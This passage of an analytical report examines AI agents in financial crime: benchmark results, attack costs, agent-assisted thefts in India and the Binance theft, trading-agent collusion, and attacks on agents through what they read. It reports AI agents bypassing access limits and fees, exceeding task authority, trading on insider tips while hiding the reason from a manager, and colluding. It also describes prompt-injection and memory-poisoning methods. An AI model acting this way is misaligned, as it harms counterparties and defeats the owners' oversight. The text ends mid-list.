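Defenders need agents that can find and repair flaws as well as exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, that tests all three skills. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, although its critics use a version with 120. In the detection test, an agent reads the code and reports the flaws it finds. In the patching test, it must remove a flaw without breaking the smart contract. In the exploit test, it must take the contract's money on a private blockchain.

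Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the detection and exploit tests with more combinations of models and supporting software. They also added 22 real thefts that took place after every tested model's release. Huang and colleagues' CyberChainBench, described earlier, tests all three skills. The best scores were:

| Test | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, original results from OpenAI and Peng and colleagues | 45.6% | 71.0% | not given here |
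| EVMbench, rerun by Peng and colleagues | 47.5% | 61.1% | not tested |
| 22 later thefts, Peng and colleagues | 65.0% | 0% | not tested |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The columns measure separate tasks. EVMbench's exploit scores come from a selected subset of its flaws, and CyberChainBench gives agents hints for exploiting flaws but not for detecting them. An agent can therefore score higher at exploiting than at detecting. Another reason, according to OpenAI, is that agents work best with a clear goal, such as draining a contract. When asked to audit code, they sometimes stop after reporting one flaw.

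OpenZeppelin (2026) criticised EVMbench's dataset because most of its audits became public before the tested models' training data ended, so the models may have seen the answers. OpenZeppelin also checked some of the newest entries and concluded that four of the flaws rated as serious could not be exploited. All four came from code for Tempo, a payments blockchain, which OpenAI had included to extend the benchmark to payment contracts.

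Peng and colleagues tested five agents on 22 thefts that avoid the problem of leaked answers. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be scored. But none of the agents, each given six hours per case, carried out a profitable theft in 110 attempts. They failed at chaining because they did not know enough about the other contracts involved, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put loans, permissions and trades in the right order.

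OpenZeppelin and BlockSec, where Peng did the work as an intern, both sell security services and benefit if customers still want human auditors. But their criticisms are specific enough for others to check, and Peng and colleagues published their data and scripts.

The difference between 0 of 110 and Mythos Preview's 12 of 12 reflects the design of the tests as well as better models. Opus 4.5 had already exploited 13 of 20 recent cases on SCONE-bench, while its successor, Opus 4.6, failed on all of Peng and colleagues' cases. SCONE-bench, as first built, gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency, so it never had to raise money for an attack, whereas Peng and colleagues made agents raise what they needed.

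A real attacker falls somewhere between the two, since they would have to arrange a flash loan but could retry eight or eighty times on a private copy. The zero result also covers only models released by February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same 22 cases with current models.

CyberChainBench supports a middle estimate. Its best agent, using GPT-5.5, scored 33.2% on cases rated as complex chains across protocols and 50.5% on multi-step cases such as flash loan attacks. It scored only 39.8% on the easiest group, so the difficulty ratings are rough. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on thefts before 2025 to 20.9% on later ones, while its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues treat the later cases as new to all their models, but some may not be, because Cheng and colleagues put the latest training cutoff in a group that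 included Opus 4.7 at January 2026.

Patching was the weakest skill. A patch had to block the original attack without blocking legitimate past transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its patches passed both checks. Most of its patches stopped the theft by breaking the contract for legitimate users too. A bank could not install such a patch on a payment system, even in an emergency.

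### What the tests leave out

Nearly all the thefts in CyberChainBench fit into a single atomic transaction. EVMbench supports only one blockchain at a time and excludes attacks that depend on precise timing. Both tests therefore omit attacks that unfold over several days, such as gaining votes in a protocol and then changing its rules. SCONE-bench excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. Tests on conventional networks include stolen credentials, but they end when the agent controls the machines.

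None of these experiments required turning control of a company network into a payment, getting the payment past a bank's checks, and moving the money through an exchange before it was frozen. An agent cannot rehearse those steps on a private copy, as it can in DeFi. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four such steps, it would complete the chain about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure where failures go unnoticed, and alarms would lower it.

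The scores could also understate the danger, because most measure what an agent does alone. According to Peng and colleagues, a hint from a person raised one agent's exploit score on EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%. A skilled criminal who knows how a lender approves payments could supply similar help. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker.

### What an attack costs

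Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a full attack on a network uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. They put the price at $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and possibly as little as $50–$100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

These are prices per attempt, and an attacker also pays for failures. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which works out to roughly $8,000–$17,000 per success. A human expert who needed 20 hours at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $3,000, so the agent was not obviously cheaper at that point. A low price per attempt means even less if the model cannot finish the attack. In the AISI results that Aldasoro and colleagues cite, only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ever took over the whole network.

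By December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $50–$100 in the July estimate for Mythos Preview. Different list prices explain some of the gap. Discounts for text that a model has already read may explain more, since such text made up 92% of the input in Huang and colleagues' exploit runs with GPT-5.5. If the July estimate left out those discounts, it was too high. Either way, the computing for an attack on a network like Zero Energy now costs less than two hours of the same expert's time.

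Searching smart contracts for flaws was cheap from the start. Xiao and colleagues' search cost $1.22 per contract, and most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker who could discard unpromising contracts first would pay less per flaw. Newer models also needed fewer tokens for each successful exploit, and the median fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models.

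### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Thieves can profit from less valuable flaws than honest researchers can, because thieves keep all the money they take. In Xiao and colleagues' search, scanning each contract cost $1.22, and 2 in 2,849 contracts had a flaw the agent could exploit, so finding one flaw cost about $1,738 on average. A thief would break even if the average flaw put that much money at risk. A researcher who reports flaws for a bug bounty, a reward that firms pay for such reports, might receive 10% of the money at risk, and would then break even only if the average flaw put about $17,380 at risk.

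In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) found the same tenfold gap for A1, an agent they built to write exploits. They estimate that if one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000. Bounties may also be getting smaller, as Aldasoro and colleagues note that most programmes are reducing payouts now that AI models can find flaws. If the reward in the example above fell to 5%, the honest researcher's break-even would double to nearly $35,000.

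This calculation applies to outsiders who rely on bounties. A project that scans its own contract avoids the entire loss, so it has as much to gain per flaw as the thief. For a contract holding $1 million, even a 0.07% chance of finding a fatal flaw is worth about $700, far more than a scan costs. The project can also scan before launch, when thieves cannot yet take anything. The tenfold gap is therefore a reason to make projects pay for scans themselves or to raise bounties, but it does not show that AI agents inherently give thieves an advantage.

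Owners cannot always fix a flaw once it is found. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected had a design that let their owners replace the code. Owners of the rest would have had to get the money out some other way if they had learned of a flaw after launch. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either contract in which their agent found a flaw. An independent rescuer recovered the money from one contract. In the other, a thief found the flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000.

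Banks can change their software, but not quickly everywhere. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that costs may favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. They add that a firm may look for too few flaws, since other users of the same software share the benefit of each one it finds. Defenders appear to be responding already. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A fix removes a flaw permanently once users install it, but until then attackers can use it to locate the flaw. ExploitBench gives agents the patch as a starting point for this task.

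Automated audits help most where somebody can act on the findings. Peng and colleagues found that nearly all of their eight agents caught six of the 22 flaws, which were simple mistakes within a single function. All eight missed four others, and only one caught another five. These harder flaws typically involved several contracts or an assumption about an outside service. A project that scans its code before launch should therefore catch many simple errors at little cost, but it still needs people to examine its connections to other protocols, a division of work that Peng and colleagues recommend. The models they tested are now nine months old, and the share of flaws that need a human auditor has probably shrunk since.

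Defenders have also had earlier access to some models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so they could fix their software. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that strength to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI has since offered GPT-6 Astra to ordinary paying customers, with safeguards. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests with prompts designed to get around those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could still get some requests through, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

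Such controls do not restrict someone who runs a model on their own computers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still weaker than the best closed models in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly worse than the best models at writing exploits and at attacking The Last Ones. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, and its later measurements found a smaller gap. If a lag of that size holds, then some time in 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that could take over Zero Energy. A bank that needs a year to replace an old system would have to start before then.

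## What has happened outside the laboratory?

AI agents did much of the work in a series of thefts from Indian lenders and payment firms in October and November 2026, according to India's CERT-In. The record theft that autumn, $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, was mainly the work of people, who worked towards it for five months and used an AI tool in one known step.

The table shows how these and two other cases rate on autonomy (how far AI acted on its own) and chaining (how far the thieves combined separate weaknesses). Autonomy is low where people chose the steps and AI helped with some of them, and high where AI agents planned and carried out most of the steps. Chaining is low where one weakness was enough, and rises with the number the thieves needed.

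| Case | How far AI acted on its own | How far the thieves chained weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Indian financial firms, October–November 2026 | Probably high for the break-ins, unclear for the payouts | High: a way in, then a payout interface, then accounts at other banks |
| Altered payment records at other Indian firms, reported in November 2026 | No evidence of AI use | Medium: a changed record and a payment that nobody rechecked |
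| Binance, 29 October 2026 | Low | High: two infected laptops, stolen credentials and a signing service |
| Truebit, a DeFi protocol, early 2026 | Suspected, without proof | Low: apparently one pricing flaw |

### Thefts through payout interfaces in India

Deccan Chronicle reported that CERT-In warned financial firms on 9 October and updated the warning in early November. By then CERT-In was calling the campaign Crafty Falcon, a name news reports also use for the group behind it. On 15 October, CERT-In had issued a separate notice on AI agents as attackers in its *Advisories*. The "financially motivated campaign" in that notice is probably Crafty Falcon, since both accounts describe publicly available AI attack tools and attackers who robbed the same victims again.

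The attackers got in through ordinary weaknesses. IANS lists cloud infrastructure, flaws in applications, stolen credentials and test systems that firms had left open to the internet. I4C, the Indian home ministry's cybercrime centre, adds misconfigured servers and complaint-handling pages, according to Ranjan. Once inside, the attackers looked for the systems that pay out loans or transfer funds automatically.

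They then sent small test payments, some of a single rupee (about one US cent), before ordering larger ones, according to Business Today's *AI hackers use ₹1 test transactions to move bigger sums* (2026). A one-rupee payment that arrives confirms that the credentials, the interface and the receiving account all work. A check that screens only for large amounts will not detect it.

CERT-In found that AI tools cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. It also found that groups of agents worked in parallel for hours to days. Both can be true because attackers may spend days searching many firms but need only hours once they are inside one. Parallel work would explain much of the time saved. Checking 30 possible routes at an hour each would take one intruder 30 hours, but ten agents working in parallel only three.

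The attackers also preferred weekends, holidays and other times when fewer people were watching. Attackers did this long before AI, but it helps fast ones more, because an attack that takes four hours can start and finish on a Saturday night, while one that takes four days will run into a working day.

Victims that had repaired only part of the damage faced another, larger attack within days, and CERT-In kept receiving reports of break-ins from firms that had acted on its earlier warnings. A firm that changes a stolen password but leaves the test system open still gives attackers other ways in. An attacker with automated tools can check these with little effort, so a partial repair protects a firm for less time than it used to.

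CERT-In classes the cases in its October notice as incidents in which "the attacker was an AI agent", which supports a high grade for autonomy. Its later warning, as IANS reports it, describes platforms that can write custom scripts, adapt malware to a system's responses and run large parts of an attack with little human involvement, but it doesn't establish how much the thieves let them do. Somebody still had to supply the receiving accounts, and probably chose when to take the money.

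### Altered records and legitimate payments

On 20 November CERT-In reported another kind of theft, in a notice also listed in its *Advisories*. The victims were outside the financial sector. Some ran payment processes linked to government, and others ran platforms that pay vendors or partners. The attackers changed the business records or approval relationships that determine who gets paid, and the normal payment process then sent the money.

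This is a business process gap, like the earlier example of the supplier's changed bank details. CERT-In warns that such a payment "may pass the usual application and approval checks", because those checks test the request without verifying the record behind it. A firm has to verify the record separately, and the victims had gaps in that kind of review.

These thefts are good evidence that thieves chain process gaps, but they are no evidence yet that AI agents do. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) reports that criminals used AI tools to manipulate payment workflows. However, CERT-In presents the AI findings as the result of separate threat-hunting (its own search for intruders) in a range of sectors, and does not link them to the altered records. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian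 Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) points out that CERT-In has also not attributed the thefts to Crafty Falcon or anyone else, or disclosed how much money the victims lost.

### What the Indian agencies have not disclosed

I4C reported unauthorised transactions worth several crore rupees in individual cases (one crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000). The published accounts of the warnings don't give the total loss, the number of victims or any names. They also don't explain which steps people took and which the agents took, or how much money the victims recovered.

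IANS says three lenders faced cyberattacks in October, but its list does not come from CERT-In. At least one of them, AU Small Finance Bank, doesn't belong in this campaign. *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bank was investigating a possible leak of customer data from an outside software platform after a group called ScarlettGroup claimed a breach. The bank said its own systems were unaffected, and nobody reported a theft of money.

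Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance company, fits the pattern much better. It lost 7.8 crore rupees, a little under $1 million, from one of its bank accounts to 82 receiving accounts, according to IANS's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026). The average was about 950,000 rupees per account, or around $10,000. EconoTimes' *Spandana Sphoorty Seeks Recovery After Rs 7.8 Crore Cyber Fraud* (2026) dates the transfers to 1 November, which was a Sunday. Spandana stopped the affected services and asked its bank to reverse the payments and have the receiving accounts frozen.

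The loss was more than 40% of the company's consolidated profit for the previous quarter, so a theft of this size can hurt a lender without threatening anyone else. Neither the company nor the agencies have publicly linked the theft to Crafty Falcon or to AI. Thieves used weekends and many mule accounts long before AI agents existed, so the resemblance is at most weak evidence of a link.

Later warnings go further than the reported facts. CERT-In has observed a few hours between entry and impact. In December, I4C cautioned that attackers "may be able to" start large volumes of unauthorised transactions within seconds, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents raise alarm over country’s banking security* (2026). That forecast is plausible because software can send payment orders very quickly once it has access.

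### Five months of preparation at Binance

Most of what is public about the theft comes from the incident report that Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, published on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched the internet for a developer tool and downloaded a version that the attackers had tampered with. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a person familiar with the incident said the attackers had advertised the tampered version so that it appeared above the real one.

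Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Replacing the computer and credentials couldn't remove that knowledge.

In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. A supposed project director made contact through a recruitment platform. The engineer had several interviews, including a video call with the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

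On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Neither The Straits Times nor Constantin describes what the tool did. An assistant that only answers questions could have helped the attackers by explaining how the company's systems fit together. If the tool could also run commands, it might have had permissions that the infected laptop lacked, and the attackers would then have hijacked an agent that Binance ran for legitimate purposes. The missing detail matters to other firms that give their staff such tools, because the two possibilities call for different defences.

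The attackers then had control for nine days before they took anything. On 29 October they worked from the second wallet developer's computer with credentials stolen from the first, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, had left five hot wallets for an address the attackers controlled. Bitcoin and other currencies followed.

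An ordinary script is quick enough for this, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that an AI agent chose the targets or ran the campaign. People found the right engineers and won one of them over, which was slow work. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group that it calls TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies any part in the theft. Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. A defence that stops 98% of attempts would still be expected to miss about one in 57.

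### Why transfers continued after Binance suspended withdrawals

Binance began investigating after an internal alert about large transfers. It then moved to suspend withdrawals, freeze the affected tokens and remove the permissions that the attackers had gained. But the last unauthorised transfer took place at 23:56 GMT, nearly four hours after the first.

Suspending withdrawals closes the route customers use to request their money. The attackers had reached the signing service behind that route, so they probably did not need to submit a withdrawal request. Binance concluded that suspending withdrawals could not stop every unauthorised transfer.

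The attackers had also used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account. Binance had to revoke the resulting authorisations to shut them out, but it had no procedure ready for doing so. Its staff built one during the theft, which slowed the response.

The losses averaged about $26 million a minute, though the rate was uneven and the first minutes probably cost more than the last. The average shows how much a missing procedure can cost when the stop button is connected to the wrong part of the system. A rehearsed way to revoke signing permissions might have saved a large sum, even if nobody could have prevented the losses in the first four minutes.

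By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, which left the attackers with around $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to repay its customers, so the company will bear the loss as long as it can afford to.

### Where the money is at risk

Most published tests of AI agents on crypto theft use flawed smart contracts, but most of the stolen money is taken by other means. In 2026, contract flaws caused about half of all crypto thefts but only about 5% of the losses, while compromised keys and infrastructure accounted for most of the losses. On those figures, the average theft by other means took about 19 times as much as the average theft through a contract flaw.

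The Binance theft was nearly six times as large as all the contract attacks in CyberChainBench combined, and almost 50 times as large as the Balancer theft.

DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* puts the DeFi sector at $130 billion, but a flaw in a contract usually exposes only the funds in that contract and its copies. Whoever controls an exchange's signing service, by contrast, can move many customers' deposits in many currencies without finding any error in the currencies' own code. Contract code is also public, so thieves and auditors look hardest at the contracts that hold the most money, and simple flaws in them tend not to last long.

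AI may therefore change the number of contract thefts more than the total loss. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn told DL News that AI has made it cheaper to search old and poorly maintained contracts. Attackers now target contracts that would yield only a few hundred dollars. A thousand thefts of $500 would sharply raise the number of recorded incidents but add only $500,000 to total losses.

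Loss shares are an unreliable guide to the future, though, because a single event can reverse them. One theft on the scale of Binance from a large DeFi lender would make contract flaws the main source of losses for that year. The shares also reflect what human thieves have been good at. If agents become much better than people at finding deep flaws in large contracts, past losses will understate the risk from such flaws.

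For now, only tests on company networks, such as AISI's Zero Energy range, resemble the costliest thefts. These tests cover just part of what happened at Binance, where the attackers relied on an advertisement and a convincing job interview to get in.

So far, attacks that relied heavily on AI have not caused very large losses. The Indian agencies describe thefts of a few hundred thousand dollars or more each, and the record loss came from patient human work. That could change quickly if a group as patient as the Binance attackers also used agents for the technical steps. Constantin notes that security experts already suspect North Korean groups of using AI in crypto thefts.

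### How can anyone tell that an attacker used AI?

A blockchain records a theft in great detail but does not show how the thief found the flaw. A thief could have an AI agent test thousands of possible attacks on a private copy of the chain, then send one transaction by hand. The ledger would look the same if a person had found the flaw by reading the code. Investigators therefore look for indirect signs, which are often weak.

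Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that attackers send identical exploit attempts to many contracts at once and probe thousands of contracts in minutes. These patterns are good evidence of automation but poor evidence of AI, because a simple script can copy one attempt to a thousand addresses. Ajayi calls the pattern consistent with "scripted or agent-driven" activity. Identical attempts may slightly weaken the case for an agent, because an agent's main advantage over a script is that it can change its approach when something fails.

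Other experts infer AI use from the choice of target. Truebit lost $26 million in early 2026 through a pricing flaw in a contract more than five years old. Urrutia thinks AI probably assisted the attack, because cheap AI searches make such old code a more attractive target. Several other researchers also speculated that AI was involved, but DL News notes that nobody has confirmed it.

The age of a contract is weak evidence that AI helped in a theft. Suppose AI helped in 30% of thefts, and that 80% of those thefts hit old contracts, compared with 50% of the others. Learning that a contract was old would then raise the probability of AI use from 30% to about 41%. These percentages are invented, but thieves without AI do also target old contracts, which limits what age can show. If a flaw has been in public code for five years, people have had five years to find it without AI.

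Speed is also weak evidence that an AI agent was involved. A script moved the XRP out of Binance in four minutes. The cut from days to hours in India is stronger evidence because it covers a whole intrusion, which involves many decisions, but a well-prepared human team that already knew a lender's software could work that fast.

Hacken and Halborn see far more attempted thefts than outsiders do, and their observations may be correct. But both firms also sell protection against these attacks, so they have little reason to offer the more ordinary explanation that somebody wrote a good script.

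CERT-In has better evidence. It examined suspicious activity forensically and found many deployments of the AI attack frameworks on servers in several countries. In a separate search across other sectors, it saw attackers change their scripts and methods in response to errors and blocked attempts. A basic script cannot do this, and a person could not easily do it in many places at once. Of the signs investigators have reported, rapid adaptation across parallel tasks is probably the most specific to AI agents. But it does not show how much a human operator steered the agents, and CERT-In has not published the logs that would let others check.

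The companies that run the models may have the fullest records. In a separate group of incidents in the October notice, AI companies' own agents entered Indian organisations' systems without authority during tests. The companies discovered this by reviewing their own activity and disclosed it, but none of the organisations had noticed. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such record with anyone else.

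## Could trading and payment agents cause such losses without an attacker?

In simulated markets, trading agents whose owners asked only for profit have learned to move prices and to stop competing with each other. AI companies have also seen their own agents get around restrictions on real websites, with little harm so far. Most of the evidence on markets comes from simulations, so it shows what agents can learn to do but not how often real agents do it.

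An honest agent can also lose its owner's money because a stranger has tampered with something it reads.

### How an agent can profit from a flaw that nobody pointed out

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and repeats the actions that scored well. If the score is profit, money made from another firm's mistake counts as much as money made from a good forecast.

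Suppose a payment firm converts yen at $0.0067 each and rounds every conversion to the nearest cent. A customer who converts one yen, worth 0.67 cents, receives a whole cent. An agent told to get the best return on a company's cash could discover this by trying different amounts. A million one-yen conversions would turn $6,700 worth of yen into $10,000. Each conversion would use valid credentials and look trivial. If the firm set a minimum of 100 yen per conversion, the agent could gain at most half a cent on 67 cents, which an ordinary fee would probably cover.

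An agent can gain more by moving a price that another system relies on. Suppose an agent manages a fund that holds a million tokens, quoted at $1 each in a thin market, and is scored on the fund's reported value. It buys $20,000 more tokens, and the quote rises to $1.05. The original holding is now worth $50,000 more on paper, so the agent's score rises and it learns to repeat the trade. A lender that relied on this quote, like the one in the earlier ETH example, would then lend the fund more against a price that the fund's own agent had raised.

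In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), an agent traded in a simulated market and controlled a language model that posted on social media. The agent learned to raise its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model traders, reports that this raised profit by about 50%, at the expense of a trader that followed the social media feed.

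Language models may not need such training. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes model-run sellers in a simulated market where buyers relied on reputations. Nobody told the sellers to cheat. About 63% of the time, probes detected an intent to drop a bad record by returning under a new identity, and about 43% of the time they detected an intent to exploit the early rounds, before feedback arrived. These figures measure intentions, so they don't show how much money buyers would lose.

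### Traders that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to collude, meaning that they compete less so that all of them earn more. The basic simulation has two informed traders, which know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors buys when the price is low and sells when it is high, without following the news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders.

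An informed trader earns (v − p) · x, where v is the asset's value, p its price and x the size of the order. When two informed traders compete, each one's order pushes the price towards the value, which reduces the profit of both. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than expected, and each unit ordered raises the price by 1. The two traders each order one-third of a unit, the price rises by two-thirds, and they earn 2/9 between them. If each ordered one-quarter instead, the price would rise by only half and they would earn 1/4 between them, or 12.5% more. But either one could then earn more by increasing its order while the other kept to one-quarter.

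The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of market situation and order size. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit just earned + ρ · best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, set to 0.01, controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ, set to 0.95, controls how much later profits count. The programs choose orders mostly at random at first, and later choose the order with the highest estimate. They can't exchange messages and have no information about who else is trading.

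Across 1,000 runs at each setting, the programs on average earned more than competing traders would. In markets with little random trading and many investors of the third kind, the last price revealed whether somebody had traded aggressively. The programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order, it earned more in that period. In the next period, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. This works as a punishment, although nobody programmed one. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would earn. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory.

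In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs placed small orders because of a learning error. When a large order lost heavily through bad luck, the program gave such orders a low profit estimate and stopped placing them, so no new results could correct the estimate. After a lucky large order, the estimate was too high, but the program kept placing such orders until further results corrected it. Only the errors against large orders lasted, so both programs settled on small ones. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, it earned more and the other didn't react. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the one based on punishment "artificial intelligence".

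Other investors lose money in both cases. In the quiet market, the two programs together earned about 108 units on average, all from the third group. Only about 10 of those units came from collusion, since traders that competed instead of colluding would have earned the rest. Collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Other investors bear these losses steadily, rather than all at once as when a DeFi pool is drained.

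Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the study rules out any such agreement. Brown disputes the word more than the result, and the other investors lose the same amount either way. The objection is stronger for the learning error, where nothing deters a program from competing. Dou and colleagues accept that an earlier definition might exclude that case.

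### Do language-model traders collude too?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test whether agents punish each other for competing. They copy a running simulated market, force one agent to compete harder in the copy, and compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the rival retaliates and makes the move unprofitable, the agents are enforcing a cartel. Without retaliation, high profits come from habit or error, and a competitor could take some of them.

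None of the untrained language models punished a rival in the trading market unless told to. Some barely adjusted their orders to the market's depth, which made them appear to collude in one market and compete fiercely in another. Of nine models that set prices in a separate game, only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

More worryingly, a small model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but not to punish price cuts. When the same model was trained instead against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match price cuts. Two copies of either version charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the second version could enforce those prices, and it did so in four of nine training runs and only against fairly large cuts. A regulator who saw only prices and profits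 couldn't tell the two versions apart.

Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning traders and found the same learning error, with at most a weak response from the rival. This is consistent with the punishment that Dou and colleagues found, because Tran and Yu's market has no investors of the third kind. Dou and colleagues predict the learning error without punishment in such a market.

Communication may make collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Ren et al., 2025), language models acting as sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Agents that run the same model may also share errors, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), and could crowd into the same trades without communicating.

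### Simplified markets and existing limits

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to real markets. The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulation chose among only 15 order sizes, and collusion weakened when there were more than a few programs. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At a thousand decisions a second, that would take about six hours to 19 months of continuous trading in a market whose rules never change. Firms can instead train their programs in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but a strategy learned there may fail against different rivals.

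Ren and colleagues report that most of the six leading language models that traded real money in Alpha Arena, a public contest, lost money over a short season. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent needs less skill to profit from a rounding gap than to forecast a price.

Firms also limit what trading software may do. EU rules require investment firms to test their algorithms, check orders before sending them and monitor trading in real time. Some crypto agents have similar controls. ElizaOS, software for building such agents, can score a proposed transaction for risk and block it if the score is too poor (Romandini et al.). These limits should stop many sudden, very large orders, but they are less suited to catching a million gains of a third of a cent each.

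Limits work better in separate software than in an agent's instructions. In one simulation that Ren and colleagues review, agents cited the rules and still attempted orders that broke them. In another experiment, GPT-4 received an insider tip while under pressure to perform. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. The strongest instruction against illegal trading cut such trades to nearly zero but did not eliminate them.

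### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent may also bypass a restriction that blocks its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did this during tests and internal use. Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. It also exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut web access in all its internal tests.

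In its October notice, CERT-In similarly said the test agents that entered Indian organisations' systems had "exceeded their task authorization", according to The Hacker News.

An agent might get round a payment limit in the same way. Suppose it may pay up to €500 at a time and receives a bill for €900. To complete its task, it could make two payments of €450, each within the limit, even though the limit was meant to prevent it from spending that much. A cap on the daily total would prevent this.

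An earlier Anthropic assessment covers more serious incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during security exercises. Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal evidence. But Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack. A payment agent has no such instruction, so the fee and token cases are probably the closest parallel.

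### Hijacking an agent through what it reads

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as text, and it can't reliably tell which text to obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a product description, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

False information can mislead a trading agent even if it contains no hidden instruction. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade. In another test, false entries in an agent's memory persisted from one session to the next. Small changes to an agent's records led to highly concentrated bets and large losses without triggering its risk controls.

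Shopping agents face the same problem. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents deal with restaurants' agents, and compares prompt injection with fake credentials and psychological persuasion. A filter that looks only for hidden commands would miss the fake credentials and the persuasion.

A second agent that checks the first may not help much, because an attacker who can influence the checker can turn the main safeguard into another weakness. In one experiment, attackers manipulated the risk manager in a team of trading agents, and its decision flipped on more than 95% of the days on which an attack was possible.

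### One purchase through an agent payment scheme

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give agents, shops and payment firms a common way to prove what a customer authorised. Suppose a customer wants running shoes for up to $120 and leaves the whole purchase to an agent.

1. The customer signs an intent mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and within what limits.
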